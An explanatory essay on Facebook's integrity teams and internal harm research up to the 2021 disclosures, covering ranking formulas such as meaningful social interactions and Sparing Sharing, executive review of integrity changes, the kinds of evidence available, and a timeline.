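# Facebook's integrity teams and internal harm research before the 2021 disclosures, and what they suggest for frontier AI developers

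## Who studied harm at Facebook, and how a finding reached a decision

Facebook, the social network Mark Zuckerberg launched in 2004, had close to a billion monthly users by 2012, when it bought the photo-sharing app Instagram. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, earns nearly all of its money from advertising. After the 2016 US presidential election, when critics blamed it for the spread of false news and Russian propaganda, Facebook assigned engineers, data scientists and social scientists to find out what harm its products did and to reduce it. Staff called this integrity work, and it covered false news, fake accounts, hate speech, incitement and harassment.

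Outsiders know about much of Facebook's internal work on harm because of Frances Haugen, a data scientist on its elections team. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* recounts that she took thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal began a series on them, the Facebook Files, that September. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also employ people to look for harm in the product that funds their salaries. How far Facebook's experience applies to them depends a good deal on who was in a position to notice a harm and who had to agree before the product changed.

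### The ranked feed and its main measure

A person who opens Facebook sees a column of posts, the News Feed. Few people read to the end of such a feed (Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs), so the order largely decides what they see. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains how software sets that order. The system collects the candidate posts, mostly from friends and from pages the user follows. For each post it estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts:

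score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A post that starts an argument, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, scores 0.45 and ranks above the photo, even though it is only a quarter as likely to be liked. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which kinds of posts rank higher.

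Engineers can also demote a post, which means ranking it lower than its predicted engagement would place it, without deleting it. The system does this when a classifier (a model trained to recognise, say, false news) flags the post. In a simulation by Narayanan, cutting a user's chance of seeing a post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold, because the post no longer spread beyond the poster's immediate network. He doesn't consider the exact numbers important. But if small demotions can have large and unpredictable effects, publishers and politicians have good reason to care about them.

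The score predicts engagement, meaning measurable activity such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, called engagement the "lodestar" of Facebook's system. Engagement is a practical target because a click gives the software immediate feedback on each post it chooses for a person. A company may also want loyal users, revenue or a healthier public life, but those don't provide such feedback. Another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a commercial reason, which is that session length, engagement and return visits represent attention the company can sell to advertisers. In her evidence to the UK Parliament, printed in the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Haugen said that sessions 1%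 shorter meant 1% less revenue.

Engineers judged a change to ranking by an A/B test, in which a random group of users got the new version and the rest kept the old one. Because users were assigned at random, a difference between the groups larger than random noise must have come from the change. A survey showing that heavy users are unhappier than light users is much weaker evidence that use causes unhappiness, because the unhappiness might be causing the heavy use. But an A/B test only covers what the engineers chose to measure, for as long as they ran it. It can easily miss a harm that builds up over years or falls on someone outside the test, such as the target of a rumour.

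*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports the routine for testing new models, as described by Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018. A team trained a model and tried it on a small subset of users. If it lowered engagement too much, the team discarded it. Otherwise, the team deployed it and kept monitoring it. Gade's engineers got an alert every few days when likes or comments fell.

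Integrity staff had a second quantity to think about, called prevalence: the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. A data scientist who was leaving Facebook in December 2020 wrote the trade-off down as a formula, in a post that leaked together with the memo *Political Influences on Content Policy*. Suppose, the author proposed, that a team's goal is

engagement − β × prevalence

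Here β is the amount of engagement the team would give up to lower prevalence by one unit. A/B tests can measure only how much a given change raises or lowers engagement and prevalence, so a company cannot use them to determine what β should be.

The author also thought the tests could undo integrity work. Some colleagues wanted ranking to give a post less credit for the activity it was expected to set off further down a chain of shares, because bad posts tend to do well there. But if managers kept judging experiments by total engagement, without this discount, an engineer could find another signal associated with the same posts, boost it, and get a winning test that cancelled the penalty. The author believed Facebook did evaluate experiments this way, but admitted to not having followed the discussion closely.

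### The teams and what they controlled

Facebook created its Integrity Teams in 2017 and embedded them around the company. It also set up Common Ground, a task force on political polarisation. Chris Cox, then chief product officer and a top deputy to Zuckerberg, championed the work. He recruited Carlos Gomez Uribe, the former head of Netflix's recommendation system, to lead the Integrity Team for News Feed. That team's job was to reduce the reach of fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts, so it was the group that worked closest to the ranking system.

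Samidh Chakrabarti ran Civic Integrity, the team responsible for elections and political harms. It had roughly 300 people in December 2020, when Facebook dispersed them into a larger organisation, Central Integrity. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* revealed the change from internal memos. Central Integrity answered to Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, whose role Horwitz later described as overseeing users' safety and discourse on the platform. Rosen told TIME that the company had not disbanded the team.

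The people who studied teenagers worked inside Instagram, which Adam Mosseri headed. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) describes them as employees from data science, marketing and product development, many with training in psychology or computer science. They ran focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers with company data on how long each person spent on Instagram and what they saw there. Top executives reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it.

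Others worked on wellbeing outside Instagram. A former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 told Hao that his team had found that users who tended towards melancholy posts moved on to increasingly negative material. He said the team proposed that ranking for these users should no longer maximise only engagement. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal, so his account is the only evidence for it.

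In 2018, Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to examine the social effects of Facebook's algorithms. Quiñonero had led the applied machine-learning team that spread machine-learning models through the company. His new group, the Society and AI Lab, started with five people and later became part of Responsible AI. Early members hoped it would eventually review AI projects and stop those that broke its guidelines. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero in September 2018 and made bias in AI models, meaning unequal treatment of different groups of users, the top priority. According to Hao, the group never got a mandate over the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. Facebook disputed her view that focusing on bias served growth, and a spokesperson said the company had built the team because it was right to do so.

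On their own, these people could choose research questions, build classifiers, run studies and post results on the internal message board. Quiñonero's group could also build tools to measure bias. But an Integrity Team needed other departments to agree to any significant change to ranking, and at Instagram even the decision about a test that hid "like" counts went to Zuckerberg.

The pay system also discouraged the research. Hao found that performance reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance. BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* reports a similar complaint, that a data scientist might give up on a long-term improvement because it would show no result within three or six months. A former Instagram researcher told Wells and colleagues, "We’re standing directly between people and their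 bonuses". Some dangers also fell outside any project. Haugen said that when she saw national security risks in her counter-espionage work, after Civic Integrity was dispersed, she no longer trusted her chain of command and knew of no other way to raise them.

### A clickbait proposal and the "Eat Your Veggies" review

For example, the Integrity engineers on News Feed had orders to reduce the reach of clickbait (headlines like "You Won't Believe What Happened Next"), which almost nobody defends. Some of them wanted to suppress political clickbait more heavily than other kinds.

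A change such as demoting clickbait began as a research note that described the problem and suggested the demotion. Engineers then trained a classifier on FBLearner Flow, an in-house platform that let staff with little AI experience build a model within days, and tried it on a small share of users. The engagement test already put the change at a disadvantage at this stage, because clickbait is designed to get clicks and a demotion that works usually reduces them.

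The data scientists had also found that the far right in the United States had a larger infrastructure of accounts and publishers than the far left. Even a politically neutral rule against clickbait reduced conservative content more than liberal content overall. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that it was hard to persuade Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy and a former deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, to accept such rules. Kaplan had become more involved in ranking after conservatives accused Facebook in 2016 of suppressing trending stories from their outlets. An internal review did not substantiate the accusation, but by then it had hurt the company's standing with conservatives.

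Kaplan's view mattered because every significant new integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from representatives of public policy, legal, marketing and public relations. Employees called this review "Eat Your Veggies". Disapproval from policy or communications staff could stop a project, and the review did stop the attempt to treat political clickbait more strictly.

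Lindsey Shepard, a product-marketing director who helped set up the process, said it arose from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. She said that engineers used to autonomy had "maybe over-rotated a bit" after the 2016 election, and that the meetings kept that in check. Kaplan said that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion, and that when he blocked others he was trying to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process". Rosen gave a different reason in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Facebook's reply the day after the article. He wrote that the company had adopted the review because critics rightly said that technology firms did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products.

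Shepard was describing a check on the people who wanted to reduce harm, and Rosen a check on products that might cause it. One meeting could serve both purposes, but the clickbait case fits Shepard's account better. Her worry deserves to be taken seriously, because a few hundred engineers who can increase or reduce the reach of political speech should be accountable to someone. It is less clear that they should be accountable to the department whose job was to keep politicians content.

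When the reviewers could not agree, Shepard said, they wrote up the different views and took them to Zuckerberg. In a short meeting, he settled the dispute over Sparing Sharing, a plan to limit the influence of hyperactive users.

Public policy staff still took part in launch decisions in 2020. *Political Influences on Content Policy* states that all significant launches in News Feed and recommendations went through a cross-functional review, which included these staff and often focused on the effect on politicians and major news sources. In July 2020 a reviewer vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations, and the recorded reason was that producers who lost traffic would probably accuse Facebook of bias during the election campaign. The memo also quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, who thought it a core problem that one policy organisation both wrote the platform's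 rules and kept governments happy.

Defenders of the arrangement said that policy staff supplied translation, local political context and knowledge of regulatory risk. The author replied that an independent team could do this just as well, and pointed to newspapers, which keep editors somewhat separate from the business side. Colleagues who commented on the memo were divided. One thought its points were probably right but feared that acting on them could hasten the company's demise and end whatever good it did. Another objected that Facebook was already removing too much speech, and found it odd that the author complained about executives interfering while asking the company to be more opinionated.

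### Kinds of evidence

What follows relies mostly on leaked documents that employees wrote at the time for colleagues. A slide shows that someone wrote it, but not that an executive read it or agreed with it. Haugen also chose what to copy. Facebook had more than 58,000 employees when she decided to act, and TIME noted that many of them had access to the same documents, so the leak probably contains a good deal of staff research and less of what executives told each other in private. Two Instagram researchers also told Wells and colleagues that some of their studies had small samples and that the causality behind some findings was unclear.

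In interviews, former staff have described meetings for which nobody kept minutes. Many of Hao's sources spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation, so readers cannot judge their motives. Former staff who left in frustration, as Uribe says he did, may also be more willing to talk than those who left content. The best-supported accounts combine interviews with documents. BuzzFeed News, for example, drew on internal files and interviews with 14 current and former employees to describe the policy team's influence.

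Witnesses who testify under oath risk prosecution for lying, but legislators often ask them about things they never worked on. Haugen was fairly careful about this in London, where she told the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill that her figure for the share of News Feed content from groups, about 60%, came from memory, and that she did not know whether Facebook had a plan for extremist groups. In *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* (Haugen, 2021), she said that the company's products "harm children, stoke division, and weaken our democracy", which is a conclusion from the evidence and needs checking against it. Facebook responded that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives (Prasad, Murphy and colleagues, 2021). That limits what she can say about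 top executives' motives but has no bearing on whether the documents are genuine.

Court exhibits are a useful check on the leak, since a lawsuit can force a company to hand over files that no whistleblower selected. But the exhibits are also selective, because lawyers file the passages that help their client, and the rest of an email thread may stay under seal.

Company replies come from people who can see the full record and have reason to quote it selectively. Rosen complained that the Journal had picked out "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. His reply is more useful than a flat denial because it confirmed that Facebook had turned those initiatives down. Percentages in such replies can mislead unless the reader checks the denominator. Rosen wrote that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, software had detected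 almost 90% before anyone reported it. By October 2021 the figure was about 97%, while Haugen said that Facebook caught only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both can be true because the first is a share of what Facebook removed and the second is a share of everything posted. If users post 1,000 hateful items and Facebook removes 40, of which software found 39 before anyone reported them, the first measure is 97.5% and the second is 4%.

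### Timeline, 2016 to October 2021

- 2016: Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher, presents findings on extremist groups in Germany. In December the company starts its programme of independent fact-checkers.
- 2017: Uribe takes over the News Feed Integrity Team in January. Facebook creates the other Integrity Teams and Common Ground.
- 2018: Facebook changes News Feed to favour posts from friends and family. In March it faces the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. In September managers tell News Feed staff that priorities are shifting "away from societal good to individual value".
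- 2019: Cox leaves the company. Instagram's researchers begin their "teen mental health deep dive". Late in the year, according to Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Facebook starts to phase out ranking models that had raised political and social posts likely to be reshared.
- May 2020: The Wall Street Journal publishes its article on the polarisation research.
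- December 2020: Facebook disperses Civic Integrity, a month after the presidential election.
- January 2021: Rioters storm the US Capitol on the 6th.
- May 2021: Haugen leaves Facebook.
- September 2021: The Wall Street Journal begins the Facebook Files.
- October 2021: Haugen reveals her identity on the television programme "60 Minutes" on the 3rd, as reported by Bauder and Liedtke (2021), in *Whistleblower says Facebook routinely chose ‘profit over safety’*. She testifies to a US Senate subcommittee on the 5th and to the UK Parliament on the 25th.

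## Research on polarisation and the proposal to limit hyperactive users, 2016–2018

Before Facebook had any integrity teams, one of its researchers had evidence that the company's software was helping extremists recruit. In a 2016 presentation, the sociologist Monica Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large political Facebook groups in Germany. Horwitz and Seetharaman, who made the presentation public in 2020, wrote that racist, conspiracy-minded and pro-Russian content swamped these groups, and that a subset of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on them. Most of the groups were private or secret.

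Lee also wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." Most of that activity came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". She concluded, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem."

### What the 64% measures

The figure is a share of joins. If 1,000 people joined the extremist groups in some month (an invented number), about 640 came through a recommendation and 360 by another route, such as a friend's invitation. The figure doesn't measure what share of Facebook's recommendations pointed to extremist groups, which could have been tiny. It also doesn't measure how many Germans joined such groups, or whether they became more extreme after joining.

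"Due to" is also a stronger claim than a count of clicks can support, because some of the 640 would have found the group anyway. Facebook could have estimated how many with an A/B test that withheld group recommendations from a random set of users, but Horwitz and Seetharaman mention no such test. A comparison with other groups would help too. If recommendations also produced about 64% of joins to gardening groups, the software was not favouring extremist groups in particular, though it was still sending them most of their new members. Since outsiders cannot read the posts in a private group, many recruits would probably not have found these groups otherwise. Lee's conclusion is therefore plausible, even if the number of extra joins was lower than her percentage suggests.

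Critics of Facebook have often cited the 64% figure without its German context. At an October 2020 hearing, Senator Ed Markey presented it to Zuckerberg as a fact about extremist groups in general (Rev, 2020). Kornbluh (2021) cited it in testimony shortly after a finding about political groups in the United States. Lee's sentence names no country, which may explain the confusion. But Zuckerberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2021 that he had seen the study and that it concerned the period leading up to the German election. Other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups. They may well have been right, but the 64% figure still shouldn't be read as a measurement for the United States.

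Facebook declined to tell the two reporters what it had done about the finding. In February 2020 Zuckerberg told a security conference that the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising.

### Common Ground and its "antigrowth" proposals

The Common Ground task force worked on polarisation through much of 2017 and 2018. Its data scientists found that some groups, often hobby groups with no ideological leaning, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. In other groups, members seemed to pick up an impulse to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise outsiders.

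The team decided that Facebook should not police opinions, stop conflict or prevent people from forming communities, and it treated the vilification of opponents as the problem. It wrote in a 2018 document, "We’re explicitly not going to build products that attempt to change people’s beliefs."

Its proposals were modest as well. If two members of a parenting group fought about vaccinations, the moderators could open a temporary subgroup for the argument or limit how often anyone posted on the subject. Another idea was to adjust the recommendation software to show people a wider range of groups than they would ordinarily see.

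Even so, the team warned in mid-2018 that these features might lower engagement. It called some of its own proposals "antigrowth" and wrote that Facebook would have to "take a moral stance". Staff wrote in a presentation that summer that people "don't trust us", and the team wanted academics and nonprofit organisations as partners to give the changes credibility.

Horwitz later told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that the work had also stalled for lack of metrics, because nobody knew how to quantify whether Facebook was making the world worse. This put Common Ground at a disadvantage in a company that settled arguments with A/B tests. The tests would measure any fall in engagement precisely, but the team had no comparable way to measure whether members of a parenting group, for example, had become less hostile to each other.

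### How Sparing Sharing worked

The Integrity engineers on News Feed came to polarisation through their work on spam and false news. They noticed that a small pool of hyperpartisan users produced a disproportionate amount of the bad behaviour. Some of these accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts.

Such accounts mattered because a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had far more influence on Facebook's ranking software than a user who did so with 15. Horwitz, in *Broken Code*, his later book on the company, compares this to a democracy in which people could vote whenever and as often as they liked. The software therefore treated the hyperactive users' favourites as popular and showed them to many people who were not hyperactive.

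In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe's team proposed a change called Sparing Sharing to weaken this effect. The system would identify extremely active accounts and give their likes, shares and comments less weight when measuring a post's popularity, without needing to judge what the post said. Posts that owed their success mainly to these accounts would then spread less, and posts that many people had shared once or twice would do relatively better.

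Neither the article nor the interview gives a formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that in one month 20 hyperactive users each share 100 links from a partisan page, while 1,000 ordinary users each share one link from a local newspaper. Suppose also that the full version of Sparing Sharing counts each hyperactive user's share as 0.1 of a share, a 90% reduction. If an executive then cuts that reduction by 80%, it falls to 18%, and each of those shares counts as 0.82 of a share.

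| Version | Weight of one hyperactive share | Partisan page | Local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Full damping | 0.1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Damping cut by 80% | 0.82 | 1,640 | 1,000 |

With full damping, the newspaper moves far ahead of the partisan page. The weaker version narrows the partisan page's lead but leaves it well ahead, so a feed sorted by these totals would still rank it above the newspaper. Without damping, the user with 1,500 interactions has 100 times the influence of the user with 15. Full damping would reduce that to 10 times, and the weaker version to 82 times. Real ranking combines many signals, so reach may not fall in proportion to the cut.

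Uribe called the chart of expected results "the happy face". It showed users on the far right and far left losing influence and those in the middle gaining it. The data scientists also thought the change would help against spam and coordinated manipulation of the kind Russia had attempted in 2016. *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook* (Barrett, 2024), a review of Horwitz's book, quotes Horwitz as writing that the change "produced integrity gains almost across the board".

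### The objections, and Zuckerberg's order

Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, and other senior executives objected to Sparing Sharing. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked the engineers to imagine a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies, and said the proposal would unfairly thwart them. Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followings.

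This is a real problem, since a rule based on volume alone would treat devoted users and spammers alike. It's less clear that the rule would have been unfair to the troop. The girls could still have posted as often as they liked, and would have lost only the extra weight that the software gave them over people who posted less. Horwitz told Community Signal that many recommendation systems avoid letting their heaviest users determine what gets recommended, because the results can be odd.

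Facebook had already accepted a narrower rule of this kind. In June 2017 it announced that it would reduce the reach of links, but not photos or other posts, from a "tiny group" of people who shared more than 50 public posts a day (Fortune, 2017). Fortune does not connect the rule with Sparing Sharing, but anyone with a keen following could have raised the same complaint against it. Meta's published policy now targets fakery more than volume. In *Inauthentic sharing*, the company says it demotes posts from people and pages that artificially boost their own distribution, for example through networks of fake accounts. Such a rule would spare both the Girl Scouts and a sincere partisan who shares hundreds of links a day.

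Kaplan also had a political objection. According to Barrett's account of the book, hyperactive users were far more common among conservatives than among liberals on Facebook, and more inclined to share misinformation, so the damping would have hurt conservative publishers and activists more. Uribe conceded that his proposals disproportionately affected conservatives in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries. His reply is a good answer to a charge that the engineers had designed the rule to hurt the right, though Horwitz and Seetharaman give no figures by country to check it against. The reply did not solve Kaplan's problem, because the conservatives accusing Facebook of bias were American.

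Kaplan also called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". The word fits Common Ground better than Sparing Sharing, which did not address civility. If it is paternalistic to decide for users how much each person's activity counts, the existing system was open to the same complaint, since it gave some users a hundred times the influence of others without their agreement.

The dispute reached Zuckerberg in late 2017. According to Horwitz's book, he listened for ten minutes and then said, "Do it, but cut the weighting by 80 percent." He also asked the staff not to bring him something like that again. Some people at Facebook saw this as a victory because the idea had survived. Horwitz judged that the proposal, at one-fifth of its intended impact, "wasn’t going to meaningfully change the platform".

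The account of the meeting comes from people briefed on it. When Representative Frank Pallone asked about it at the March 2021 House hearing, Zuckerberg said he had reviewed the proposal along with many others but did not specifically remember the 80% reduction.

Uribe left Facebook, and the technology industry, within the year. He said he was frustrated by executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics. Facebook also adopted weakened versions of some other proposals, including one to promote news stories that a broad range of users engaged with, and penalties for publishers who repeatedly shared false news or sent readers to pages full of advertisements.

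### The change of priorities in September 2018

By 2018 executives had less patience for this kind of work. Eli Pariser, who had discussed polarisation with Facebook officials, dated the change to the Cambridge Analytica scandal that March. He said he had seen sincere soul-searching after the 2016 election, but the mood had since become that "the media hates us no matter what we do", so the company might as well brace for criticism.

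In September 2018 managers reorganised the News Feed team and told staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". People who were present said this meant that if users wanted to view or post hostile content about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress it unless it broke a specific rule. The change removed much of the reason for Common Ground, which had been trying to reduce vilification that the rules allowed.

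Chris Cox, who had championed the research, left several months later over Zuckerberg's move towards private encrypted messaging rather than over integrity work, although people involved said he had lost most of his arguments about integrity work. The remaining staff no longer had a senior advocate. Common Ground disbanded, and although the Integrity Teams continued, many of their senior members left the company or moved to Instagram.

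Executives also had an intellectual reason for doubting the researchers. Newton reported in a May 2020 column, *How to think about polarization on Facebook*, that executives had closely read a working paper by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. The paper was about affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. The economists found that this gap had grown faster in the United States than in any other country they studied, and had shrunk in several large countries where internet use was high. The American rise was concentrated among older people, and much of it came before digital media.

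That is decent evidence against blaming Facebook for national polarisation as a whole. It says little about Lee's finding, because a country can grow calmer on average while a recommendation tool steers people into extremist groups. The point about older people is also weaker than it looks. Barrett reports that company researchers warned Nick Clegg, a senior policy executive, in 2020 not to rely on it. Their own work had found that older users consumed far more false information on Facebook than younger users, despite spending less time there. Clegg used the argument anyway after the Capitol riot. Meta told Horwitz that research on the topic was mixed. The internal work does not prove that Facebook polarised older people, since reading false stories is not the same as hating the other party, but it does weaken the assumption that they were barely exposed.

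### Rosen's reply, checked

Guy Rosen answered the Journal in May 2020 mostly by listing things Facebook had done over the previous three or four years. He wrote that some of these steps had come "at the expense of revenues". Newton considered the initiatives "all real", and added that there can be good reasons to turn down a team's suggestions. Horwitz did not dispute that Facebook had made changes either, but told Community Signal that his question was whether they were large enough to solve the problem as the engineers saw it.

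Some of Rosen's claims need little qualification. The fact-checking programme began in December 2016 and, by his count, had more than 60 partners working in over 50 languages. Horwitz and Seetharaman themselves reported penalties for publishers of false news and pages overloaded with ads, which supports his claim about misleading and spammy links.

Two of Rosen's figures are weaker evidence about polarisation than they seem. He cited a "robust integrity team" of more than 35,000 people. Zuckerberg told the Senate that October that more than 35,000 people worked on "content and safety review", and told the House in 2021 that they went through queues of flagged posts. The figure therefore counts people who applied the rules, hardly any of whom could have proposed a change to ranking. Rosen's hate-speech percentage was a share of removals, so it didn't measure how much stayed up. Barrett quotes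 company analysts who estimated that Facebook might act on only about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

The promise on recommendations was the item closest to Lee's finding. Rosen wrote that Facebook stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared content that fact-checkers had rated false. Newton noted that the same week, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz joined an "alternative health" group and immediately saw suggestions for groups related to white supremacy and the QAnon conspiracy theory. That was one person's experience, but there is better evidence on a broader promise that followed. Zuckerberg told senators in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups as a precaution before the election. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) tested this with a panel of more than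 1,900 users and found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most in December were political. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) reported that an internal investigation had confirmed the failure, which the company blamed on technical issues. Zuckerberg made the ban permanent in January 2021. In June, The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reported that the suggestions were still appearing.

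Rosen put the 2018 News Feed change first on his list, as a way to show people more from friends and family and less divisive news. Ortutay (2018) reported the change in *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*, the day after Facebook announced it. But according to The Wall Street Journal (2021), the company's own data scientists had concluded that the new ranking made angry voices louder.

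## The 2018 ranking formula and the warnings about anger

The News Feed change at the top of Rosen's list introduced a new measure of what people did on Facebook, called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. The company announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mosseri (2018) explained to users in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts they might want to discuss with their friends and place those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over posts from publishers and businesses.

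Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

Staff also discussed a less publicised reason for the change, a decline in user activity. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites memos and training videos that described how comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and how personal posts had been declining for years. Some employees feared that users would eventually leave. According to a 2020 memo, the teams who studied the decline never really worked out its cause, though they suspected that professional content, especially video, was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

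Both reasons could be sincere. An employee in one training video gave both, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But MSI was a count of interactions such as comments. That was enough to track whether activity was reviving, but improving wellbeing also required finding out whether users felt better.

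### How the points worked

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* uses an internal note of 21 December 2017 to reconstruct how the News Feed team chose its weights. The team had adopted MSI as its goal in November and had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and learned that they cared more about who responded to them than about the type of response. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared.

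The team also used experiments that gave some people slightly more likes and others slightly more comments to estimate how many additional original posts each kind of feedback would prompt. The weights therefore partly reflected how well a like or a comment encouraged someone to post again. That was useful for reversing the decline in posting, but it's a poor guide to whether the exchange did anyone good. Jenna Burrell, of the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note mentioned no survey about the content of the posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant research had led to MSI and that the company had tested three versions on some users before the launch.

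Metz's article gives the weights for the first half of 2018. The later weights come from Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and from Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021).

| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | None reported |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry) | 5 | 4 in 2018; 1.5 in 2020; then 0 for angry and 2 for love and sad |
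| Reshare | 5 without added text, 30 if "significant" | 1.5 in 2020 |
| "Significant" comment | 30 | Still high in 2020 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | Unknown |

The accounts disagree only about the points for event replies. Metz reports 15, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant reply.

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "You are a complete idiot" would therefore count, but "Sorry for your loss" would be one word too short.

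Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were. Interactions between members of the same group counted for half, and those between strangers for 0.3. To rank a feed, the software applied the weights to predictions about each user, as Narayanan reconstructs it:

score = closeness × [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(emoji reaction) + 5 × P(reshare without text) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …]

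Suppose one person posts a photo of a rescued dog, and another writes that parents who allow phones at the dinner table are lazy. Facebook shows each post to 1,000 of that person's friends. This example uses invented response counts and a closeness multiplier of 1 for friends.

| Response | Dog photo | Phones at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 200 likes = 200 | 30 likes = 30 |
| Emoji reactions (5 points) | 20 love = 100 | 40 angry = 200 |
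| Reshares without text (5 points) | 0 | 20 reshares = 100 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 5 comments = 150 | 40 comments = 1,200 |
| Total | 450 | 1,530 |

The dog photo gets 225 responses and the complaint about parents gets 130. But if the software predicts these responses correctly, it scores the photo 0.45 for an average viewer and the complaint 1.53, more than three times as much. Most of the difference comes from the comments.

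The closeness multiplier could offset much of this. If all the responses to the complaint had come from strangers rather than friends, its total would fall to 459, barely ahead of the photo. But the multiplier doesn't help when friends or relatives argue with each other.

The change helped the business. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that listed revenue and time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that had risen during 2018. The two findings may concern different measures of time, but the later note makes the change look like less of a sacrifice.

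### What publishers and parties reported

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was doing best. His example, according to Hagey and Horwitz, was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

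Peretti had a commercial motive to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But in November of that year, a Facebook researcher checked part of his claim and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. A publisher could therefore profit from provoking readers, though this doesn't prove that the new ranking caused the pattern, since people may always have clicked on links that others were fighting over. The researcher compared the feed to fast food and warned that some publishers would provoke readers for profit.

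Mosseri had already told publishers in his announcement that pages whose posts drew few comments could lose the most reach, while pages that got friends talking would lose less. He added that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. The software could detect a crude request such as "comment YES if you agree", but posts that made people angry could draw comments without any such request.

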